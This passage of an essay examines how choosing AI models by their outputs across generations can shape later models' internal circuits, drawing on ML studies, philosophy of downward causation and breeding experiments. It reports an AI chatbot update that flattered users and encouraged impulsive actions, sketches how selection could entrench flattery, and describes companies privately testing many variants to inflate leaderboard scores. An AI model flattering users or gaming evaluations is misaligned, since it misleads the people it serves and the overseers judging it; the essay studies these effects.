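In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested curation over several generations, to imitate what happens when people publish a model's useful answers online and a developer trains the next model on them. They gave 1,000 problems in each of three planning domains to a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The domains were Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze).

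A program checked every plan. For each solved problem, the researchers kept the shortest plan that any generation had found so far and broke ties by choosing the attempt with less written reasoning. They then fine-tuned the current model on these attempts to make the next one. After five generations, the average number of solved problems had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban.

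Most of the improvement in Blocksworld depended on the filtering. The base model solved 52 problems. The fifth generation solved 154 with filtering and 79 without it, although the filtered version trained on 356 examples and the unfiltered one on 4,017. All generations worked on the same 1,000 problems, so these results don't show how well the models would plan on new problems.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 if the checker accepts an answer y and 0 if it doesn't. For N answers, the reinforcement-learning update follows

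(1/N) Σ R ∇log P(y).

Rejected answers add nothing to the sum, which leaves ordinary training on the accepted answers, multiplied by the share the checker accepts. This equivalence is exact for answers from the current model, but answers from earlier generations need extra weights. Whoever decides which answers to keep is therefore setting a reward, even without meaning to. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against a model's safety training.

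The later models didn't show all the traits the filter selected for. The filter favoured short plans, but later generations found longer ones. In Blocksworld, the base model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The later models were solving harder problems, and when two generations solved the same problem, their plans were often equally long. The filter also slightly favoured shorter reasoning. Reasoning became a little shorter in Blocksworld and Sokoban but longer in Rovers.

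Corrêa and colleagues ran the process for up to ten generations and saw no clear signs of collapse, though progress slowed after the fifth. They measured only outputs, so the longer plans could come from new planning circuits or from more reliable use of old ones. They also filtered answers rather than choosing between checkpoints.

### Choosing whole agents

An older experiment with game-playing agents is closer to the case of the ten checkpoints. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained five generations of agents in XLand, a simulated world where they find, move and hold objects. Each generation was a population of agents trained by reinforcement learning. When one agent clearly outperformed another on a set of validation tasks, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its weights, and slightly changed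 the copy's training settings. At the end of a generation, the researchers picked the best agent and had a new population learn partly by imitating it, so its traits passed to the next generation through its outputs rather than its weights.

In the first two generations, the researchers picked the agent that earned some reward on the most tasks. After that, they picked the one with the highest score at the tenth percentile, which measures how well an agent does on its weaker tasks. This score rose from 23% of a reference level after two generations to 82% after five. The training objective and the opponents also changed, so selection wasn't the only cause. In a separate test, the researchers trained eight agents without copying the better ones, and the best agent's performance was about 20% lower than with copying.

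The fourth generation also kept training alongside the fifth. The fifth did better even after the same amount of training, so starting again with a good teacher worked better than continuing to train the old agents.

The researchers recorded one trained agent's activations over 30,000 episodes and mapped them, placing similar activations close together. From an activation's position on the map, they could tell whether the agent was holding an object or was in a state that earned reward, although the agent never received the reward as an input. Because they analyzed only one agent, the results don't show how these representations changed from one generation to the next.

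The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from the fifth generation in a game where an agent could choose between two spheres, one of which its opponent also wanted. Later checkpoints avoided the conflict more often, even though this didn't necessarily earn them more reward there. Training on other games could have caused this change without selection.

DeepMind used distillation again for a later agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). A student did much better than a teacher of the same size, even when the teacher's training was counted as part of the student's. Later rounds of distillation helped less than the first. Bauer and colleagues suggest that agents learning from scratch form bad representations early on, and that a student with a teacher can avoid them. If so, distillation improved the agent's internal representations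 as well as its scores, but they measured only the scores.

### When the best performer is a poor parent

The highest-scoring checkpoint may not lead to the best next model. Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) tested this in *Search-E1* with models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training cycle began with reinforcement learning. The model then learned from a frozen copy of itself that was given a list of the searches from one of the model's own successful attempts. The model was trained to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the list.

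During the second of these distillation rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 43.8%. The average entropy of its token probabilities fell to 69% of its value at the start of the round, meaning the model became much more certain about what to write next. Liang, Ma and Chen then ran the same reinforcement learning from several checkpoints of that round. Accuracy after this training was 43.7% from a checkpoint with 86% of the original entropy, but only 43.2% from the last checkpoint, which had been the most accurate beforehand.

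Their reinforcement learning compares five attempts at the same question, and gives each attempt the signal

(R − average R) / standard deviation of R,

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. This happens about 6% of the time if the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and 77% of the time if it has a 95% chance. A model that makes nearly the same attempt every time also has fewer chances to discover a better one. Liang, Ma and Chen found that the low-entropy checkpoints made fewer distinct attempts.

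They therefore chose the most accurate checkpoint among those that kept at least 85% of their entropy. With this rule the model reached 44.0% after three full cycles, compared with 43.4% without it. The differences are small, but both comparisons favour the less certain parent. The better parent didn't help immediately, since it led to 43.7% and the last checkpoint already had 43.8%. The benefit appeared after the third round of distillation.

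Entropy is a property of the output probabilities, so this experiment doesn't show which circuits changed. It is still an example of a correlated response that a team would not want, since accuracy and certainty both increased with training time.

The same problem can occur when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. They commonly start from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the one that best predicts example answers held back from training. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often the wrong checkpoint. A model with a low loss imitates the examples well, but preference training requires it to tell better answers from worse ones.

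Li and colleagues instead estimated how well each checkpoint's probabilities already agreed with the preferences, which requires no extra training. The checkpoint they chose led to a win rate up to 67.6% higher in relative terms, after correction for answer length. An increase of that size would turn a win rate of 10% into about 17%, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that even in ordinary fine-tuning, validation loss and the quality of a model's answers can diverge, although some evidence from smaller classifiers supports choosing by loss. A short trial of the next training stage could be a better guide than loss, since it would have told Lu and colleagues' branches apart.

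Searching for longer doesn't guarantee a better final model either. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeatedly designed training data for a model, starting from the same base model each time. The agents beat their first valid attempt in 14 of 24 settings. But of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower score, and the rest matched the best. By definition, no later attempt can beat a search's best score, so noise alone would produce many such declines. The declines are still a good reason to keep earlier checkpoints.

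### Following a trait through the generations

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a model's trait builds up over repeated retraining. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. Researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as mystical optimism or misanthropy, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When the models learned by imitating answers or documents, the traits usually faded or stayed the same, and rarely grew.

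The result was different with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour some answers over others. Traits reliably grew when each model continued from the previous model's weights, but they only persisted or faded when the researchers reset the weights in every cycle.

This affects the earlier calculation for ten checkpoints, in which an unmeasured trait rose by 0.23 standard deviations per round and by 1.15 after five rounds. That calculation suits a line in which each model continues from its parent's weights and keeps what earlier rounds added. If every generation restarts from the same base, the trait's whole distance from the base, d, has to pass through the outputs each time. Suppose choosing the winner adds s to this distance and the student keeps a fraction f of the total. The next distance is then

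d′ = f(d + s).

With f = 0.5 and s = 0.46 as before, the trait rises by 0.23 standard deviations after one round and 0.45 after five, and never exceeds fs/(1 − f) = 0.46. The random changes also level off, with a standard deviation after five rounds of about 0.6 instead of 1.1. If students kept 90% of the distance (f = 0.9), the trait's limit would be about 4.1 standard deviations. Restarting from the same base therefore greatly weakens the long-term effect of selection when the outputs carry the trait poorly, and weakens it much less when they carry it well.

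Without selection, the trait shrinks by the same fraction with each generation. If students keep 90% of their teacher's trait, about 35% of the original remains after ten generations. If they keep half, about 0.1% remains.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a way to measure this fraction for a hidden trait. The researchers repeat the owl experiment for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the same base model on filtered numbers from the previous copy. In each generation, they measure how often the model names owls and how far its activations have moved from the base model's along a fixed direction associated with the preference. The paper's title suggests that the trait fades slowly and that models can carry it inside without showing it in their answers.

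Only this study and DeepMind's XLand experiment include measurements of internals, and each lacks something the other has.

| Study | What the researchers chose | How the next model began | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* | Best agent | New agents imitated it | Scores in every generation, activations of one trained agent |
| Bauer and colleagues | A teacher | New student imitated it | Scores |
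| Corrêa and colleagues | Correct, short plans | Parent's weights | Problems solved, plan and reasoning length |
| Liang, Ma and Chen | Successful attempts, then a checkpoint | Parent's weights | Accuracy, entropy of output probabilities |
| Li and colleagues | A checkpoint | Parent's weights | Win rate |
| *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* | Number sequences that passed a filter | Same base each time | Preference and activations in every generation |

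Nobody appears to have measured models' internals over the whole loop of selection and retraining yet. Researchers could do so by extending the owl chain. In each generation, they would train ten students instead of one and let the student with the best score on an unrelated test write the next set of numbers. They would also run chains in which they pick that student at random. If the activations consistently moved further with selection than with random picks across many chains, choosing by output would have changed an internal trait that nobody selected for.

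## In what sense does selection at a higher level govern processes at a lower one?

Suppose researchers extended the owl chain in this way and found that activations moved further when they chose the best student than when they picked one at random. The choice would clearly have mattered, even though the researchers judged whole models only by their answers and gradient descent made every change to the weights. Saying that the choice shaped the circuits means that something at the level of whole models helped determine what happened among their parts.

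In 1974 the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about living things and called the effect downward causation. Philosophers still dispute whether it is a special kind of causation, and biologists disagree about how much selection can do beyond removing what doesn't work.

### Jaws and levers

Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, retell Campbell's main example, the jaw of a worker ant or termite. A jaw is a lever. If a muscle pulls with force F at a distance a from the joint, then at a distance b from the joint the jaw bites with a force of

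F × a / b.

If a jaw muscle attaches 0.2 mm from the joint, the bite force 1 mm from the joint is one fifth of the muscle's pull. Attaching it at 0.3 mm would make the bite 50% stronger, but the muscle would have to shorten more to close the jaw. Campbell observed that real jaw muscles attach where an engineer would put them to get the greatest force at the distance where the jaw works.

Chemistry explains how an ant's jaw forms. DNA determines which proteins the cells make, and the proteins build muscle and shell. But DNA that built a feeble jaw would obey the same chemistry. To explain why ants have the DNA they do, Campbell argued, we have to mention that ants with better jaws left more offspring, and that which jaws are better depends on the law of the lever. Laws at the higher level therefore "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances".

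The jaw can influence DNA without breaking any law of chemistry. Martínez and Moya point out that within one generation, causation runs only upwards, from DNA to jaw. The jaw's effect on DNA appears only in the next generation, when some DNA has become more common because of the jaws it produced.

The rules of addition could play the same part in a line of models. A checkpoint with a circuit that carries digits correctly gets more sums right and is more likely to become a parent, even though no single weight follows the rule for carrying. The fact that 7 + 8 is 15 would then be part of the reason later models have that circuit. But selection has much less to explain here than it does with the jaw. Mutations arise regardless of whether they improve a jaw's bite, so selection has to explain nearly all of the jaw's fit to its task, whereas gradient training has already fitted a model's circuits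 to addition before anyone compares checkpoints.

### Can selection explain every fit?

Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, extended the argument beyond biology. They argue that a process can satisfy a requirement by luck, because something guided it there, or because selection removed the processes that didn't. Luck is a poor explanation for anything that happens regularly, and guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. So selection should be part of the explanation wherever processes regularly satisfy a requirement.

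One example is gravel on a road. Tyres keep moving the stones in the middle, but seldom touch those at the edge. If a stone has a 1% chance of reaching the edge each day and then stays there, 97% of the stones will be at the edge after a year, even if cars push stones equally in every direction.

Gradient descent is an awkward case for this argument because it moves the weights in a calculated direction instead of trying out variants and discarding the bad ones. Bickhard and Campbell could reply that engineers arrived at gradient descent by trying many methods and keeping what worked. That may explain why developers use gradient descent, but it doesn't explain why a particular network adds with the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm.

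### Selection as a top-down cause

The physicist George Ellis (2012) argues more broadly, in *Recognising Top-Down Causation*, that causes can act from higher levels on lower ones. He counts X as a cause of Y if changing X reliably changes Y in a given context. Software affects electrons in this sense, because loading a photo editor instead of a word processor changes how electrons move through the same chip.

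His examples also include selection. A physicist can create order in a mixed stream of particles by passing it through an apparatus that separates their spin states, then discarding all the particles except those in a chosen state. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) distinguishes this from cases in which a higher level changes how lower-level elements behave. In selection, the higher level changes which elements there are, by altering or deleting some according to a criterion.

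By Ellis's definition, a benchmark has a causal effect on the weights of later models if replacing it with another benchmark would reliably change them. A team could test this by running several lines of models with one benchmark and several with another, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their circuits.

For Ellis, another mark of top-down causation is that many different lower-level arrangements can do the same higher-level job. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) calls a set of such arrangements an equivalence class, and treats the class, not any one member, as the cause. Clock and pizza networks would both belong to the class of networks that add correctly. An accuracy test selects that class but doesn't affect which member a team ends up with. So the better a case fits this account, the less we can infer from selection about the particular circuit inside.

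### Do the lower-level causes already suffice?

In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished between two ways a whole might affect its own parts, at the same moment or at a later one. A whirlpool exists only because its water molecules are moving in a circle, so if it also caused that motion at the same moment, the motion would in effect be causing itself. But a flying bird's present motion can cause its tail to be somewhere else a second later without this circularity. Selection between generations is like the bird's flight, because the winning model succeeds before the next model's weights exist.

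Another of Kim's objections also applies to later effects. Let M be a higher-level property, such as a checkpoint's accuracy of 82%. Let P be the lower-level conditions that give rise to M, including the weights and the activity of the chip during the test, and let P* be a later state in which a disk holds this checkpoint and no other. If P is enough to produce M, and M is enough to produce P*, then P is enough to produce P*, and M seems to add nothing as a cause.

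He says we can avoid the problem by accepting that M is nothing over and above P. This is easy to accept for a benchmark score, because anyone with the model's answers can calculate its accuracy, and nobody needs to claim that the score has causal powers of its own. We can then say that the score caused the team to keep the checkpoint, as a short description of a very long series of physical events.

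In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) asks whether Kim's argument would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. If it did, neither scores nor the circuits in a neural network would have causal powers, because those circuits are themselves patterns in the behaviour of transistors. Anyone who says that circuits cause a model's answers therefore can't use this argument to deny that scores affect which circuits survive.

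In *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (2023), Ellis argues that the set of causes is complete only when it includes the interactions between all levels, and that randomness among molecules leaves room for higher levels to make a difference. In *How causal is “circular causality”?* (2026), Schmietendorf reports that current debate tends to favour reductionist readings but is far from settled. One such reading is Mark Bedau's weak emergence, in which a higher-level cause is just many lower-level causes added together, but we can fully work out its effects only by simulating them step by step.

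Bedau's account fits neural networks well. The training program specifies every update, so there is no need to assume an unexplained influence from a higher level. But nobody has a general shortcut for predicting which circuits will form, so researchers usually have to train the network and see.

### Parts that are along for the ride

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, propose dropping causes between levels. In their account, a part is at a lower level than a whole only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the whole does. Causes operate within one level, and parts are related to wholes by constitution, meaning that the parts' activity makes up the whole's activity.

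They give the example of Hal, whose muscle cells take up more glucose after he starts a game of tennis. Playing tennis partly consists of nerve signals arriving at muscles. The signals make the muscles contract, contraction uses up the cells' energy supply, and this starts the reactions that consume glucose. These are all ordinary causes, and once we have described them, we don't need a separate force from the game to the cells to explain why the game appears to change them.

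In another example, Ignatius pushes a cart of hot dogs to a street corner. The hot dogs arrive because they are in the cart, not because of anything they do. Craver and Bechtel describe parts like these as carried along for the ride, while Hal's cells are enlisted in it.

The two cases correspond to two kinds of component in a winning checkpoint. An idle lookup table like Vollmer's passes to the next model as the hot dogs reach the corner, although it did nothing to help the checkpoint win. A circuit that adds numbers also passes to the next model, but it is enlisted, because its activity is part of scoring well on the test.

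On this view, a team's choice of a checkpoint is an ordinary cause, not a downward one. The team is much larger than a circuit but is not made of circuits, just as a general killed by a virus is not made of viruses. The team's decision to delete nine files affects their contents in the ordinary way.

Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, thinks critics of downward causation use too simple an idea of a level. Biological levels are related by integration, emergence and control as well as composition, and ecologists and evolutionary biologists have developed detailed accounts of these relations. His objection has some force for an animal that regulates its own cells, but less for a checkpoint, which is a stored file that doesn't regulate anything while a team decides whether to keep it.

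### Constraints from above

Many defenders of downward causation now describe it in terms of constraints. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation* (1995) illustrates the idea with a snow crystal. The properties of water molecules give every snow crystal six-fold symmetry, but they don't determine its exact shape, which depends on small accidents while it grows. Once formed, the shape restricts where molecules can be. Similarly, no physical law requires a particular triplet of DNA bases to stand for a particular amino acid, but now that organisms depend on the genetic code, their cells treat departures from it as errors.

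An equivalent in lines of language models is the tokeniser, the fixed list of words and word pieces that a program divides text into. Many different lists would work, but once a model has been trained with one, its weights depend on it. A team that continues from those weights will usually keep that list even if a better one exists.

Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that lower-level laws leave several outcomes open and the larger structure determines which one occurs. Schmietendorf considers it speculative that structures fill this supposed gap, and notes that the usual mathematical theory of such systems has none, because its equations fully specify how the parts behave. A training run has no such gap either, since the starting weights determine the final ones once the data, the random seed and the order of the arithmetic are fixed. A chosen checkpoint constrains its successors only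 by supplying those starting weights.

*Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes a kind of downward causation that is closer to gradient training than to selection. Flack proposes that simple feedback becomes downward causation when components adjust their behaviour in response to estimates of something they have computed together, and she includes deep neural networks among her examples. During training, every weight changes in response to a loss that depends on the whole network's output, whereas selecting among finished checkpoints leaves the weights in each one unchanged.

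### Does selection only filter?

In the disputes so far, both sides can accept the same account of what happens and differ only over what to call it. A disagreement between the philosophers Elliott Sober and Karen Neander matters more for later models, because it is about whether selection helps create new traits.

Sober's example was a classroom where every child reads at third-grade level. The school admitted only children who could, which explains why nobody in the room reads worse. But it doesn't explain why any particular child can read at that level, which would require describing how that child learned. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains how common a trait is in a population but not why a particular individual has it.

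Neander replied that this is true of a single round of selection, but that selection in nature is cumulative. Martínez and Moya illustrate her point with a box of balls, eight of which are numbered to match eight holes in the bottom. Someone shakes the box until every numbered ball is in its own hole. Suppose, for simplicity, that each ball has a one-in-eight chance of landing correctly on each shake. All eight would land correctly together about once in 17 million shakes. But if each ball stays put once it lands correctly, filling all eight holes takes about 21 shakes on average.

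Her biological version has three genes, G1, G2 and G3, each slightly better than the one before. G3 is a short mutational step from G2 but a long one from G1. Suppose G2 mutates to G3 once in 10,000 births, and G1 once in 100 million. In a population of 1,000, G3 would appear about once every 100,000 generations if everybody had G1, and about once every ten if everybody had G2. By making G2 common, selection makes G3 far more likely to arise.

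The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky described this as selection channelling mutation. A gene can mutate only from the form it already has, and past selection helped shape that form. Martínez and Moya combine his idea with Campbell's. Selection on whole animals changes which DNA is present in the next generation, and that DNA limits what mutation can produce next.

These arguments don't quite refute Sober. If we ask why one animal has G3, the immediate answer is that it inherited G3 or that a mutation occurred. Selection is part of the answer when we ask why the species has G3 at all. The species question usually matters more to developers, who want to know what kinds of circuit will appear in their future models rather than why one copy of a model has the circuit it does.

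### Filtering and creating in a line of models

Sober's account is enough to explain a single round of selection among ten finished checkpoints. Training formed every circuit, and the team's choice determined which of them remained. A later round can differ because new circuits form from the weights the team chose earlier.

Suppose circuit C forms in 20% of training runs that start from a model with circuit B, but in only 0.1% of runs that start from a model without it. Of ten candidate models, three have B and none has C. If a team picks one at random and trains ten successors from it in separate runs, there is about a 27% chance that at least one successor will have C. If the team instead picks the model with the highest test score, and B raises the score enough that a model with B always wins, the chance is 89%, even though nobody tested for C.

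These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the large difference between 20% and 0.1%. If C formed in 20% of runs from either kind of parent, choosing between the parents would not change how often it formed. Pythia models of different sizes use the same method to find the name that completes "John gave a drink to", which suggests that some circuits arise from many starting points. But Lu and colleagues' branches kept different amounts of refusal after identical training, so starting weights do affect at least some later behaviour.

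How each model is produced from the previous one also matters. Bickhard and Campbell describe evolution as a ratchet, in which one stable form makes the next more likely, and they stress that this works only if new forms last. B can last if each model continues from its parent's weights, but a student trained from scratch has to learn B again from its teacher's outputs. If it fails, each generation becomes an independent random draw, and Neander agreed that selection creates nothing in that situation.

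They also distinguish constraints that remove variants after they have formed from constraints that prevent variants from forming. Selecting a finished checkpoint removes variants, while choosing an architecture or a training recipe can prevent them. Bali and colleagues, for example, made attention heads more alike across copies by changing the optimiser. Ending a training run early because it is going badly falls between the two. A team that selects recipes by their results can therefore rule out whole families of circuits without examining any of them.

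Bickhard and Campbell add that selection tends to favour lineages whose variants still work, as it may have done on Picbreeder.

### Two kinds of multilevel selection

Selection can also act on wholes and their parts at the same time. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha distinguishes two ways of defining a group's fitness, following work by John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the number of offspring its members leave. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of new groups the group produces.

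Suppose the members of group A leave 60 offspring, which scatter, while the members of group B leave 30, which stay together and found three new groups. A is twice as fit as B by the MLS1 count. A's fitness is zero and B's is three by the MLS2 count. MLS1 is suited to explaining why a kind of individual becomes common, and MLS2 to explaining why a kind of group does.

For models and their circuits, MLS2 is usually the better fit, because a checkpoint's offspring are other models, which we can count without counting circuits. When a team copies a checkpoint, it copies every circuit exactly once, so copying can't make one circuit more common than another in the same model. *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* (Gould and Lloyd, 1999) treats interactors (things that succeed or fail as units) as the causal units of selection, rather than replicators (things that pass on copies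 of themselves). On this view, the unit of selection is the checkpoint being tested, even though the next generation inherits a list of weights.

Some methods select among the individual parts of a model. Minitron, for example, kept or removed layers of Llama according to how well the shortened model performed. This is closer to what Ellis means by deleting lower-level elements than choosing among finished checkpoints is.

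Parts can even compete during training. Many large models contain subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which can lead the router to send it still more. Experts that win this competition grow stronger instead of leaving copies. Developers commonly add a correction to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

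### Hens selected by the cage

Parts can succeed in ways that damage the whole, and the geneticist William Muir's experiment with laying hens showed that selection on the whole can counter this. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. If a breeder picks the hens that lay the most eggs, some of them may have laid well by keeping their cage mates from food, and their daughters would then make worse cage mates.

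Muir (1996) instead housed hens with the same father in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family as a group. He didn't trim their beaks, though farmers commonly do so to limit the damage from pecking. The table compares the second generation with later ones.

| Measure | At the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
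| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The selected hens survived twice as many days, while their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Their mortality fell to about the 9.1% seen among Muir's unselected hens, and nearly all of that fall had happened by the third generation. Because the unselected hens lived alone, we can't tell from them whether something else also made the shared cages less deadly over the same period.

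Muir made a cleaner comparison in a later experiment with Japanese quail, published in 2005. He bred two lines for body weight over 23 rounds of selection. In the first line he considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and in the second he also included their effect on its cage mates. The second line gained about half a gram per round. The first showed no measurable gain, and more of its birds died as the experiment went on.

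Selecting hens as groups also changed their physiology. Cheng, Muir and colleagues reported in 2001 that hens from a line selected for good group survival and productivity had less dopamine and adrenaline in their blood than hens from a line selected in the opposite direction. Muir had selected families for survival and egg production, not for hormone levels, but as with Belyaev's foxes, the hormonal difference was probably not an accidental side effect.

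The cage experiment is mostly a case of MLS1, because the chosen families contributed individual hens to the next generation and the aim was to breed a better kind of hen. It also doesn't separate selection among groups from selection among families, because the birds in each cage were sisters or half-sisters. Relatives share genes, so a gene for gentleness tended to benefit birds that also carried it. Cages of unrelated hens would have differed less from one another, so selecting among them would have had less effect.

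Unlike hens, circuits inside one model have no separate offspring, so copying a whole checkpoint can't reward a circuit for harming its neighbours. But gradient training can strengthen a circuit that lowers training error through a shortcut, such as recognising the usual wording of a question, even if this makes the model worse at unusual questions. If some candidate checkpoints have a weaker version of this circuit, a team could favour them by selecting for performance on unusual questions, much as Muir favoured families with fewer killers.

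### Selecting whole ecosystems

Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial Ecosystem Selection*, selected whole communities of thousands of species. They grew thale cress, a small weed often grown in laboratories, in pots of sterilised soil to which they had added a little living soil. After each generation they weighed the plants, took soil from the three pots out of 15 with the heaviest plants, and used it to start the next set. In another line they did the same with the smallest plants. The seeds always came from the same stock, so the plants couldn't evolve and any inheritance had to come through the soil.

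The two lines diverged over 16 generations, although plant weight also fluctuated widely from one generation to the next. The researchers got a similar result when they selected pond water for its acidity. They selected by output alone and never identified the microbes responsible.

A pot of soil has no genes of its own, and biologists have questioned how reliably one community resembles its parent. When someone transfers a small sample of soil, chance affects which species it contains. If samples hold an average of two cells of some microbe, each sample has a 14% chance of holding none. Even if every species is transferred, their proportions can change before the next measurement because some grow faster than others.

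Xie, Yuan and Shou simulated the problem in 2019 with communities of two microbial species that together made a useful product. Progress could easily stall, because the best community often did well because of a chance mixture of cells that its offspring didn't share. It helped to control how much of each species went into the offspring communities, and to breed from several good communities instead of only the best one. By contrast, Blouin and colleagues selected microbial communities for low carbon dioxide emissions over 21 generations, and estimated in 2015 that 52% of the variation was heritable. Both the variation and its heritability fell as the experiment continued.

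Copying a checkpoint avoids these difficulties because the copy keeps every weight in place. In distillation, the student receives only the information in the teacher's outputs on the chosen texts. A mechanism rarely used on those texts could therefore be missing from the student, just as a microbe can be missing from a soil sample. The teacher may also have been selected because of lucky sampled answers, and the student wouldn't inherit that luck. Xie, Yuan and Shou's advice to breed from several good parents may therefore be useful for models too.

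### Hidden variation and heat shocks

Selection on wholes can also change how their parts respond to disturbance. In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington used the name canalisation for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite moderate changes in genes or environment. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. A small push sends the ball up the side, but it rolls back to the valley floor.

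Canalisation hides genetic variation from selection. Two flies can have different genes but identical wings, so a breeder who looks only at wings can't choose between them. Similarly, tests on ordinary photographs didn't reveal the differences among the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

Waddington used heat to reveal such differences in fruit flies. In an experiment published in 1953, he kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours at a sensitive age, and about 40% grew into flies that lacked a small vein across the wing. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment each generation. After about 14 generations, a few flies in the selected line lacked the vein without heat, and he bred from these to obtain lines in which most flies lacked it. He called this genetic assimilation, because a response that had needed an outside trigger no longer needed one.

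Selection can explain the result without any inheritance of acquired traits. Suppose each fly has an inherited tendency to lose the vein, which varies between flies with a standard deviation of 1, and loses it if the tendency is more than 3 above the original average. If heat adds 2.75 to the tendency, 40% of heated flies lose the vein but only about 0.1% of unheated ones do. Now suppose selection raises the average tendency by 1. Then 77% of heated flies lose the vein, and so do 2.3% of unheated ones. More unheated flies lose the vein because the breeder has been selecting for the tendency to lose it.

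This explanation requires the flies to differ genetically at the start, and assimilation generally failed when biologists repeated the procedure with highly inbred flies. Fanti and colleagues argued in 2017 that some of the variation may be new, because the heat treatment itself can cause mutations, which selection then preserves. In both accounts, the breeder chose flies by their wings and thereby changed how wings develop under ordinary conditions.

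The same could happen in a line of models if a team always tests checkpoints with a special instruction. Suppose the instruction is to ask for confirmation before deleting a file, and the team keeps the checkpoint that follows it most reliably. If the checkpoints differ in their underlying tendency to ask, and the next model inherits some of the chosen checkpoint's tendency, later models might begin to ask without the instruction. An unwanted response could become permanent in the same way, for example if the instruction also made checkpoints slightly more likely to flatter the user and flattery raised their test scores.

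No one appears to have tested for this in language models. A team could test every generation with and without the instruction, and run other lines in which it picks the parent at random. It would also have to keep the instruction out of the training data, because Blank and colleagues' cat experiment shows that a student can acquire an instructed preference from its teacher's outputs without any selection between checkpoints.

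## What do the companies' own model lines show?

AI companies have built long lines of models, testing candidates at every step. Their archives could probably show how choosing models by their outputs affects the way later models work inside, but outsiders see very little of this material. The public record covers a few of these choices in detail but has much less about the models that followed.

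### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. By the paper's count, Google tested 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

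A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same checkpoint twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The margins of error on the identical checkpoints were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high by luck. If the variants also differed in real quality, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner would score about 31 points above the average, but about half of that lead would be luck, which a later model can't inherit.

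Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from picking the best variant. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants but about 100 from testing only 10, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues report that developers usually finish with several candidates that are about equally good overall but have different strengths, because their post-training or its settings differed. A clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one becomes the official model. Developers are then selecting by output among candidates that probably differ inside. Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly Meta or Google selected, because they couldn't see the private variants' final scores. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, so a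 leaderboard winner may never have been used to build a later model.

Testing on the Arena also gives a company more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. If a company's next model does better on the Arena, the cause could be the variant it chose, the prompts it collected while choosing, or both.

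### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update did well on tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

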